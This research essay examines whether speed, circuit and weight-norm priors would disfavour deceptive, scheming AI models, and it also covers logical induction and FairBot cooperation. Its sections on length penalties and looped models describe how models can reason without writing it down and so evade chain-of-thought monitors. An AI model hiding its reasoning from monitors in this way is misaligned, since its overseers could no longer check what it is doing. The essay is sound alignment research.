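The design of the tapes limits these savings. Williams's method has to read its input repeatedly, but during an episode BoMAI's world-models can't go back along the tapes of actions and random bits or move along the unbounded tape. Anything they need to read again has to be on the bounded tape or in their internal states. If a harmful model needs a billion bits of data about the outside world that can't be compressed, it needs about a billion units of Space however slowly it runs, because recomputing saves working memory but not the memory that holds the data. The threat to the assumption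 is therefore greatest if a harmful model can work from a short description of the outside world by doing a long calculation.

A small difference in Space is enough for the theorem, but it requires a steeper penalty. In the earlier example, the harmful model had a 100-bit advantage and used 20 more units of Space. If recomputing reduced the difference to one unit, β would have to be below 2^(−100) for BoMAI to choose the harmless model. Each unit would then carry a penalty of more than 100 bits. An accurate model that needed a million more units than a crude one would have to predict the data better by over 100 million bits before BoMAI chose it, compared with about 6.6 million bits when β is 1/100.

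## What the training of neural networks charges for

Speed priors and circuit priors describe a choice among programs or circuits of different sizes. Critics object that deep learning makes no such choice. Developers fix a network's layers, their width and the connections between them before training starts. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters, mostly the strengths of its connections, to reduce its error. The network takes the same number of operations to run whatever values its parameters have. A penalty on running time would therefore be the same for an honest network as for a deceptive one, so it would not favor either.

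### Scarcity inside a fixed network

The usual reply is that a fixed network still has a limited amount of computation to divide among its uses. Neurons that compute whether to deceive are unavailable for the task. On this view, the architecture excludes programs that don't fit but does not rank those that do.

Suppose a network has 60 layers, the task needs 40 of them in sequence and scheming needs another 10. Both fit, so the architecture does not penalize scheming. But if every extra layer improves performance on the task, a scheming network makes more errors because it has only 50 layers left for the task. Gradient descent can reduce those errors by removing the scheming.

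The reply therefore holds only where the task can use all the computation available. This is plausible for predicting text, which has no obvious point at which more computation stops helping. But the loss may be too small to matter, as *Scheming AIs* acknowledges. Another common reply is to restrict the prior to algorithms of a single size. This fits deep learning better, but running time then has no role in the ranking, so any preference among networks of the same size has to come from something else.

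### Weight norm

One candidate is weight decay, in which developers shrink every parameter slightly at each training step. In the simplest form of gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty increases with the strength of each connection, and a connection of strength zero adds nothing to it.

This differs from counting connections. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal and a later neuron needs it at full strength. The later neuron can read the signal from one of them through a connection of strength 1, or from all 100 through connections of strength 0.01 each.

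| Measure | One connection | 100 connections | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.01 | 100 connections |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Number of connections | 1 | 100 | one connection |

Ordinary weight decay can thus favour the larger circuit. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, finds a closer link to circuit size for a weighted sum of absolute values. The setting is residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to the signal it receives. A simplified version of the measure is

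R = Σ |θ_i| · ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖,

where θ_i is a parameter and the second factor is the typical size of the change in the network's output f per unit change in that parameter.

The link comes from pruning. Suppose we delete connections at random, with those that have larger terms in R more likely to be kept, and strengthen the remaining ones to compensate. Roughly R²/ε² connections are then enough to keep the typical error at ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, 10,000 connections are enough, however large the original network was.

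Jacot's proof uses a more complicated version of R and also covers the other direction, from circuits to networks. Together, the two directions guarantee that minimising the norm finds a circuit no larger than roughly the square of the smallest circuit's size. If the smallest circuit has 10,000 gates, the one found could have about 100 million, so the guarantee doesn't establish which of two circuits training would favour when their sizes fall within that range. Jacot also leaves open whether gradient descent reaches the minimum.

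Hubinger's construction of a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive also applies when weight norm is the cost measure. But its disputed assumption would need a new defence, because a network that searches for a policy might not have the smallest weight norm.

### How much parameter space a function occupies

Some functions result from many more parameter settings than others, so random parameters are more likely to produce them. Suppose a network's parameters take up 1,000 bits. A function that requires particular values for 20 of these bits, and works whatever the other 980 are, results from 2^(−20) of the possible settings. A function that requires particular values for 50 bits results from 2^(−50) of them. These are the weights Solomonoff's prior gives to programs of 20 and 50 bits, and running time doesn't affect them.

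*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that if a simple function fits the data, it might take relatively few random draws to find a network that fits. In the example, the 20-bit function would take about a million draws. The paper also describes 2025 experiments by Mingard and colleagues, in which a function's probability under random parameters fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Changing the networks to a more "chaotic" regime weakened this preference for simple functions and made the networks generalise worse. The preference therefore depends on how developers set up the network.

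The total number of parameters can't explain the preference for some functions over others. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats the number of parameters, multiplied by the bits needed to store each one, as a possible description length, but within one architecture this product is the same for every function the network can learn.

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the prior that matters most is a function's likelihood under the distribution of starting parameters. In some theoretical models of infinitely wide networks, training hardly changes the internal features, so a fast or small circuit that is unlikely at the start would have almost no influence. But practical networks learn new features, so the starting distribution is a less reliable guide to the result of training.

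The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) models learning as compression, where the total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the function plus the number needed to describe the data given the function. If a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty per example, while a more complex rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.1, the shortcut has the lower total below 2,250 examples and the complex rule has the lower total above that.

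On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks changed the features they relied on in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data made the networks more robust when it ruled out a misleading shortcut, but in other cases it led them to learn complex, unreliable cues. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise doesn't assume that simplicity bias always helps, and uses a frequency-based measure to distinguish its role in different kinds of image task.

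All this evidence comes from ordinary prediction tasks. If the same bias determines which goals a model acquires, it resembles a penalty on description length, so it does not support the argument that deceptive models are at a disadvantage because they are slower.

### Double descent

Hubinger uses double descent, an experimental pattern, as evidence against speed priors. As networks get larger, their errors on new data first fall, then rise to a peak, and then fall again. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. Larger networks take more computation to run, so Hubinger treats size as a measure of speed. By that measure, the fastest network that fits the data is the one at the threshold, where generalisation is especially poor.

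Hubinger limits this argument to total computation. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a heavy penalty on depth might do little harm. A commenter rejected the argument because double descent experiments vary width, and networks of the same depth run at about the same speed.

The disagreement is over the cost measure. Doubling the width of every layer makes a network about four times slower if speed means total work, but leaves its speed nearly the same if speed means depth. Under the depth measure, double descent provides almost no evidence about the prior.

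Even for total work, the evidence is indirect. The experiments compare network sizes, whereas a circuit prior compares the functions that networks compute, and a very wide network can compute a function that a small circuit could compute. A bias towards simple functions can have more effect above the threshold, where many parameter settings fit the data, than at the threshold, where few do. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger models seem to have an additional simplicity bias, which helps prevent overfitting but requires much more computation and memory. Double descent is therefore a good reason not to pick the smallest network that fits, but a weaker reason to reject a preference for small circuits inside a large network.

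### A deliberate limit on connections

OpenAI researchers tested a preference of roughly this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense networks and gradually reduced the number of nonzero parameters, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

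To see what the networks had learned, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings needed 12 nodes and 9 connections.

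Allowing fewer nonzero parameters while keeping the total fixed made the circuits smaller but the models less capable. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed made the circuits smaller and the models more capable. Choosing which million of a billion parameters to make nonzero takes about 11 bits per nonzero parameter, and doubling the total adds about one bit to each choice, so a larger network can express more with the same number of nonzero parameters.

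These results support the reply about scarcity, since a tight enough limit changes how a network computes. But this limit is very different from a penalty on running time. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely to match the most capable models. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable.

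Limiting a model's connections can make a fault easier to find without preventing it. To tell whether a list was nested, one model averaged a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The circuit had only 7 nodes and 4 connections, so the researchers could see that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on longer lists.

### Penalties on written tokens

The fixed-size objection fails for models that write out a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer. These models make one pass through the network for each token they generate, so a longer chain takes more computation even though the network's size stays the same. The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* identifies length penalties as a primary way to make this reasoning more efficient. Developers apply them during reinforcement learning, which rewards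 a model for good answers. They resemble a penalty on running time, with each token as one step.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three such rules:

- Cutoff: the model earns a reward only if it gives the correct answer within a fixed number of tokens.
- Target: the prompt states a length, and the reward falls with each token above or below it.
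- Relative penalty: a correct answer earns more if it is shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem, and less if it is longer.

They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict the trained model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its chain of thought. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the chain raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, for example, the score is 12/40, or 30%.

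| Model and rule | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, relative penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, relative penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, target | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but the number of tokens saved predicted the loss poorly. Changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with changes in length and at 0.87 with changes in consistency, which is how often a model gives its most common answer to a repeated question. No explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable. The cutoff shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without reducing faithfulness, perhaps because it gives no incentive to shorten chains that are already short enough.

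The researchers also tested monitorability, which here means whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can tell that a cue, such as the user's opinion, changed the answer. Monitorability mostly survived when the chain was shortened, since admitting such an influence may take only a sentence. It could decline under very heavy compression, and the decline depended on how much shorter the chain had become, not on its final length.

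The effect of a penalty also depends on the task. In an experiment in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a model had to track coin flips, which conflicted with a length penalty. It began to use abbreviations that readers could not interpret with certainty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that reasoning can be long enough for the task but still leave out information a monitor needs. It proposes training for monitorability directly, which substantially restored monitorability in models that compression had made harder to monitor.

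### Computation that leaves no text

A token count doesn't measure how much computation goes into each token. Suppose one model writes 1,000 tokens and runs its layers once per token, while another writes 600 tokens and runs the same layers twice per token. The second model writes 40% less but makes 1,200 passes instead of 1,000. A penalty on tokens favours the second model, and a penalty on total computation favours the first.

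Models that reuse their layers in this way already exist. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines the Ouro models, which can repeat their layers a chosen number of times. Going from four repetitions to eight doubles the computation in those layers for each token, but the number of written tokens stayed fairly stable on most of the eight tasks. Across 32 comparisons, changes in token count did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

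Ordinary improvements in training can also increase the work a model does without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chains contain. Models reason better without a chain after some changes of architecture, and when they have lower perplexity (less uncertainty about the next token) after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

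A length penalty does not apply to any of this unwritten work. It would lower the reward of a model that wrote out its scheming, but not of a model that could do the same reasoning within the passes it already makes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls, and proposes that all leading developers publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

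## Logical inductors and the class of traders they must withstand

Speed priors weight programs by their computational cost, whereas logical induction uses that cost to define a class of traders. A logical inductor assigns prices to mathematical sentences, which serve as its degrees of belief, and no polynomial-time trader can exploit these prices. The usual machine models all give the same set of polynomial-time traders, and therefore the same set of logical inductors. However, the definition guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

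### Beliefs about unproved sentences

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. This is provable, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would more sensibly give it a probability of 10%.

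An AI agent could need this kind of belief when it deals with an unfamiliar program. The agent may want to know how likely the program is to cooperate before it has found a proof either way (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

In logical induction, a program revises its probabilities every day, so that they become fully consistent only in the limit. This avoids the need to compute a single, finished set of consistent probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences about arithmetic give values that no program can compute, and that the most natural weakening they found has the same problem.

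### Prices, traders and exploitation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes its method as a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents 70% confidence that the sentence is true. A "deductive process" publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

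Each day, a trader submits a strategy for buying and selling shares. The strategy can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but its orders must vary continuously with those prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", by buying whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling whenever it wasn't.

We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and the deductive process publishes it on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $5 before then, and afterwards the profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

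Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total, but are worth at least $10 once the deductive process outputs "A or B".

The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Intuitively, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, if the prices repeatedly failed to reflect a pattern that some polynomial-time method could find, a trader could use that method to exploit the market.

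### How the algorithm answers every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts:

1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each of the first n programs for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in this list.
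2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b and scales down the copy's trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars. It then adds all the copies together, giving trader number k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b).
3. It searches for prices at which this combined trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Because strategies are continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

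The combined trader therefore gains less than $1 in total, which means no single trader can exploit the market. If one could, some budgeted copy of it would gain without limit. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that copy and can lose at most $2 on all the others, so it would also gain without limit, contradicting the $1 bound.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The algorithm as published is impractical because, for each candidate set of prices, it checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. With 30 sentences, that is over a billion assignments.

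No logical inductor can run in polynomial time. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the inductor ran in polynomial time, a trader could calculate the price in advance and so know whether the sentence was true. It could buy when the sentence was true and sell when it was false, gaining at least 50 cents each time. The requirement that trades depend continuously on prices wouldn't prevent this, because the trader would be working from the day number instead of reacting to the price.

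### Where time limits enter

A trader's running time on day n must be polynomial in n itself, as if n were written in unary, with n strokes. This allows far more steps than a limit based on the number of digits in n. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so on that day a cubic limit allows 10^18 steps if it is based on the day number but only 8,000 if it is based on the digits.

Many of the theorems concern a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and require that some program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Deciding whether the sentence is true can take any amount of time. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and we can prove this for any single input by running the program, but there is no general proof. The price on day n of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" will still approach $1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would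 take far longer than n days.

A third limit applies to deferral functions, which set a later day f(n) on which to revisit a sentence from day n. Computing f(n) must take time polynomial in f(n), rather than in n, so that traders on day f(n) have time to work out which earlier day it corresponds to. The function 2^n qualifies, but a function that equals n + 1 or n + 2 depending on the result of a 2^n-step calculation does not, unless that result can also be found in polynomial time.

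| Guarantee | What must be efficient, apart from the traders |
|---|---|
| Every price converges, and the limits are consistent probabilities | nothing |
| No price converges to $1 without a proof, or to $0 without a disproof | nothing |
| If every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, the price of the nth on day n approaches $1 | writing the sentences |
| If the truths in a sequence look random, the price approaches their frequency | writing the sentences |
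| Prices have no average bias when earlier answers arrive in time | writing the sentences, the deferral function, deciding the earlier sentences |
| Today's price matches the expected price on day f(n) | writing the sentences, the deferral function |

Deferral functions also help with claims that are true or false in groups. Suppose one distant digit of π decides the first claim, another decides the next 10 together, another the next 100, and so on. The share of true claims may then swing up and down forever, even though 50% is a sensible belief about each new group. One theorem handles this by limiting the total weight its tests give to the days between n and f(n), so that a large group doesn't count as many independent tests.

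The only limit that depends on the machine is in the theorem on average bias. The theorem requires the answer for day f(n) to be computable in O(f(n + 1)) steps, and a machine that squares running times could break that condition. This dependence seems harmless. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the condition as meaning that a polynomial-time machine can find earlier answers before the next prediction, so a quadratic limit should also work.

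The deductive process and the inductor have no time limit. They only have to be computable.

### Smaller and larger classes of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly for convenience. They note that limiting traders to order n² steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. The algorithm works for any class of traders that a program can list, including linear-time traders, but an inductor built for a smaller class may lose some of the guarantees.

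The published proofs show which guarantees are at risk, because each one constructs a trader that would exploit a market without the desired property. The proof that limiting prices are consistent uses traders whose strategies take only order log n steps to write. The proof that a sentence's price cannot converge to $0 unless the sentence is disprovable uses a trader that takes order n³ log n steps, which slightly exceeds a cubic limit. A faster trader might also work, so this guarantee could still hold for a market that only has to withstand cubic-time traders, but it would need a new proof.

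Other proofs rely on the fact that combining polynomials gives another polynomial. This matters in at least three ways:

- If a program can write the nth sentence in polynomial time, it can also write sentence number n² in polynomial time, so the inductor eventually learns the sequence at that faster rate. With a cubic limit this can fail, because writing sentence n² could take n⁶ steps.
- A trader may have to work out all its earlier trades again to know how much it has at risk. If each day's trade takes n³ steps, this takes about n⁴/4.
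- Several proofs use one trader that imitates n others. If each of them takes n³ steps, the imitator takes n⁴. The results that depend on this include the theorem that prices, once they match their limiting values, stay close to them.

Requiring an inductor to withstand a larger class of traders, such as exponential-time traders, preserves the guarantees and adds new ones. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an inductor for polynomial-time traders contains one for exponential-time traders. We obtain it by keeping only the prices and theorems from days 2^(2^n) and renumbering those days 1, 2, 3 and so on. An exponential-time trader takes at most c · 2^(n^c) steps on its day n, for some constant c. For large n, this is less than 2^(2^n), so a polynomial-time trader could copy the strategy on the original day 2^(2^n) and do nothing on the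 days between. If the exponential-time trader exploited the selected prices, its copy would exploit the original market.

The new day 5 is the old day 4,294,967,296, so the traders' greater power comes entirely from the renumbering. The reverse doesn't hold, because the prices on the discarded days could be anything and might never converge.

One can also limit traders' memory instead of their running time. A polynomial-time trader can use only a polynomial amount of memory, so the class of polynomial-memory traders includes every polynomial-time trader. The algorithm can list the polynomial-memory traders by capping each program's memory instead of its steps, and stopping a program once it has run long enough that it must be in a loop.

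An inductor needs more computation to withstand a larger class of traders. On day 20, a trader with n³ steps can name at most 8,000 sentences, while one with 2^n steps could name up to about a million. The brute-force check might then have to cover up to 2^1,000,000 assignments of true and false, instead of 2^8,000.

### Claims that take n³ or 2^n steps to decide

Suppose the fastest method for deciding the nth claim in a sequence takes n³ steps on one machine and n⁶ on a slower machine that squares running times. On day 100, this is a million steps on the first machine and a trillion on the second. Traders limited to order n³ steps have time to decide the day's claim on the first machine but not on the second.

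Even on the first machine, the published proof doesn't quite fit within the limit. The trader needs the earlier answers to keep track of its open bets, so by day 100 it has to decide all the claims so far, which takes about 25.5 million steps.

A polynomial limit removes both problems, because n³, n⁴ and n⁶ are all polynomials. On either machine, a polynomial-time program can decide each claim and output the claim if it is true or its negation if it is false. These outputs are all theorems, so their prices on day n approach $1. The inductor therefore learns to price the original claims correctly by day n.

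Consider the claim that binary digit number 2^n of π is a 1. Known methods take roughly 2^n steps to decide it, too many for a polynomial-time trader on day n. If half of these claims are true, and this remains so however an efficient procedure selects among them, even using the market prices, then the price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. By day 2^n, traders have had time to calculate the digit, so for large n the price is close to $0 or $1 by then.

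Limiting traders' memory instead of their time changes this result. In 1997, David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula for calculating a distant binary digit of π without storing the earlier ones. The calculation still takes roughly 2^n steps, but only order n memory cells. Traders with polynomial memory could therefore calculate the digit on day n, and the price would have to approach the correct answer by then.

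| Limit on traders | Claims that take n³ or n⁶ steps | Binary digit 2^n of π |
|---|---|---|
| order n³ steps | depends on the machine | no guarantee from the published proofs |
| polynomial time | correct by day n | 50 cents on day n, if no efficient pattern exists |
| polynomial memory | correct by day n | correct by day n |
| exponential time | correct by day n | correct by day n |

"Correct by day n" means that the error in the nth claim's price on day n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

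### No guarantee for any particular day

Because the definition ignores constants, it gives the same result on different machines. For the same reason, the market must withstand even polynomial-time traders that are far too slow for any real computer, but only eventually, and that may be extremely late.

We can also change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, and it will still meet the criterion. For example, we could set every price on day 23 to zero, or replace the prices for the first trillion days with nonsense. An AI system that relied on such prices could meet the criterion and still have useless beliefs throughout its working life.

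A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a deadline after which the theorem's price always stays above that threshold. We could then test whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a threshold that the price fails to stay above after its deadline. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

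This result rules out a computable deadline that covers every theorem, but not useful deadlines for narrower sets of claims. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence. They suggest testing simplified logical inductors in limited domains, with traders that run in constant or linear time.

### Other theories of bounded reasoning

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had used an explicit time limit in an earlier paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2015). Their test uses claims about the first digits of numbers too large to calculate. Benford's law, a pattern observed in many collections of numbers, suggests that the first digit should be 1 about 30.1% of the time. To pass, an algorithm must assign a first digit of 1 a probability that approaches this figure.

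The paper's algorithm assigns a probability to sentence number N by searching for a simple set of similar sentences and checking what fraction of those already settled are true. It considers only sets that a program can recognise within T(N) steps, where T is a function the user chooses. The algorithm takes longer than T(N) by a factor that is polynomial in N and logarithmic in T(N). This bound is much more specific about running time than logical induction is, but it brings back the dependence on the machine. If T(N) is N³, a set that takes N³ steps to recognise on one machine could take more on another, and the algorithm might then use a different fraction.

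Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) instead requires both the reasoner and its rivals to run in polynomial time, a limit no logical inductor can meet. An estimator receives a random instance of a problem and guesses the answer as a number. It is optimal if no polynomial-time rival has a noticeably lower average squared error, where the allowed difference shrinks as the instances get larger. Some of the existence results, however, give the estimator "advice", extra information that depends only on the size of the instance and that no program has to compute. The theory also covers random instances from a known source, whereas a logical inductor must assign a probability to every sentence in its language.

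*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. An agent faces a series of choices, and competing hypotheses each recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must test every efficient hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn at least the predicted reward. It learns to value a bet on apparently random digits at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor does.

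This agent needs far less computation than the published logical induction algorithm. If every hypothesis takes order g(t) steps in round t, an agent can meet the standard in order g(t) · q(t) steps, where q(t) can be any easily computed function that grows without bound, however slowly. If the hypotheses run in cubic time, the agent could run in order t³ log t steps. But which hypotheses run in cubic time again depends on the machine. Moving to a machine that squares running times could push a hypothesis over the cubic limit, and the agent would no longer have to test it.

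## Proof-based cooperation and the length of proofs in symbols or lines

A proof-based agent acts on what it can prove about another program. Its search needs a limit, because it would otherwise run forever when no proof exists. The limit is usually on the number of characters in the proof. Limiting the number of lines or the search time instead can change which agents cooperate, and an agent with a limit on lines may not be a program.

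### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, so two selfish players who meet only once both defect.

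The game changes if each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. A player could submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of such a program would defect against each other.

FairBot is less fragile. FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

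### Löb's theorem without a length limit

FairBot comes from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues analysed a version with no limit on proof length, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates. When two of these FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems circular.

Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. Let S be a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, and let P be any statement. If S proves "if P has a proof in S, then P is true", then S proves P. Here P is "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof in S, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. S can prove this from the programs' source code, so by Löb's theorem S proves P, and both programs cooperate.

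The same argument doesn't lead to defection. FairBot defects only when its search fails, and S cannot prove that a search for a proof will fail, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

The unlimited FairBot cannot be implemented, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers worked on these agents, reported that some readers doubted the results would carry over to finite computations. If proofs are limited to a fixed number of characters, each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof, which is itself about a further proof, and so on until the limit is reached. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two such programs would do. Around 95% guessed that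 the search would fail and both programs would defect.

Earlier work on limited proofs by the logician Pavel Pudlák didn't settle the matter. Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that these agents' code often refers to the length of proofs about them, a case Pudlák's results did not cover.

### Critch's bounded version

Critch (2016) proved that two copies of FairBot_k do cooperate if k is large enough. The journal version is Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system S, given here in the simplified form that Critch and colleagues use:

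- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in order log k characters.
- Proofs in S can define and expand abbreviations.
- For some constant e, any proof of n characters has a second proof of at most e · n characters that verifies the first.

Write □_n X for "X has a proof of at most n characters". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. Suppose S proves that, for every k above some k₁,

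□_f(k) p[k] → p[k].

Then there is some k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

For two FairBots, p[k] is "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and f(k) is k. The supposition is true by definition, since FairBot_k cooperates with its copy if p[k] has a proof of at most k characters.

The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. If f(k) is k, then g(k) can be √k.
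2. Construct a statement Ψ[k] that is equivalent to "if Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]". A standard method in logic produces self-referring statements of this kind.
3. Suppose Ψ[k] does have such a proof. Verifying it takes at most e · g(k) characters. Combining the proof with its verification gives a proof of p[k] of about (1 + e) · g(k) characters, plus order log k. This is less than f(k) for large k, so by the supposition p[k] is true.
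4. Step 3 shows that if Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k] is true. That is what Ψ[k] states, so S has proved Ψ[k] for all large k at once.
5. Applying this general proof to one particular k adds only order log k characters, mostly for writing k. The result fits within g(k) characters, so the condition in Ψ[k] holds, and p[k] follows.

Suppose e is 100 and k is a trillion. Then g(k) is a million, and the proof in step 3 takes about 101 million characters, far below the limit.

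The nested proofs therefore never have to be written out, because one self-referring statement stands in for all of them.

### Why the notation for k matters

The limit f(k) has to grow faster than log k because the proof has to include the numeral for k. A trillion takes 13 decimal digits, which is negligible next to a limit of a trillion characters. If S had only unary numerals, the numeral for k would fill FairBot_k's entire k-character limit. No proof about FairBot_k's code would fit, so two copies would defect.

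Critch and colleagues state the growth condition as f(k) > c · log₂ k for some positive constant c and all large k, but c can't be arbitrarily small. Let p[k] be the false statement "k is not equal to k", and let f(k) be less than the number of characters in the numeral for k. Any proof of p[k] must contain that numeral, so no proof fits within f(k) characters. The implication □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] is therefore trivially true, and the theorem would prove p[k] even though it is false.

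Most other changes of notation affect only the threshold k₂. Encoding a 100-character alphabet in binary takes seven bits per character, so a proof of 500,000 characters becomes 3.5 million bits. A FairBot with a limit of a million symbols could find the proof in the original alphabet but not in binary. The theorem holds in both notations for large enough k, but a particular pair of FairBots can switch from cooperating to defecting.

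### Two agents with different limits

Suppose FairBot_m meets FairBot_n, where m is 5,000 and n is a number with 6,000 digits. If FairBot_n's code spells out n, a proof that quotes this code is too long for FairBot_m, so FairBot_m defects. FairBot_n then can't find a valid proof that FairBot_m cooperates, so it defects too, however large its limit is.

Critch solves this by adding a small allowance to each program's limit for the length of its opponent's code. With this allowance, FairBot_m and FairBot_n cooperate whenever m and n are both above some threshold, even if one is far larger than the other. The same holds for other programs, as long as each one cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation fits within its limit plus the allowance, a property Critch calls G-fairness.

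### Agents that cooperate by default

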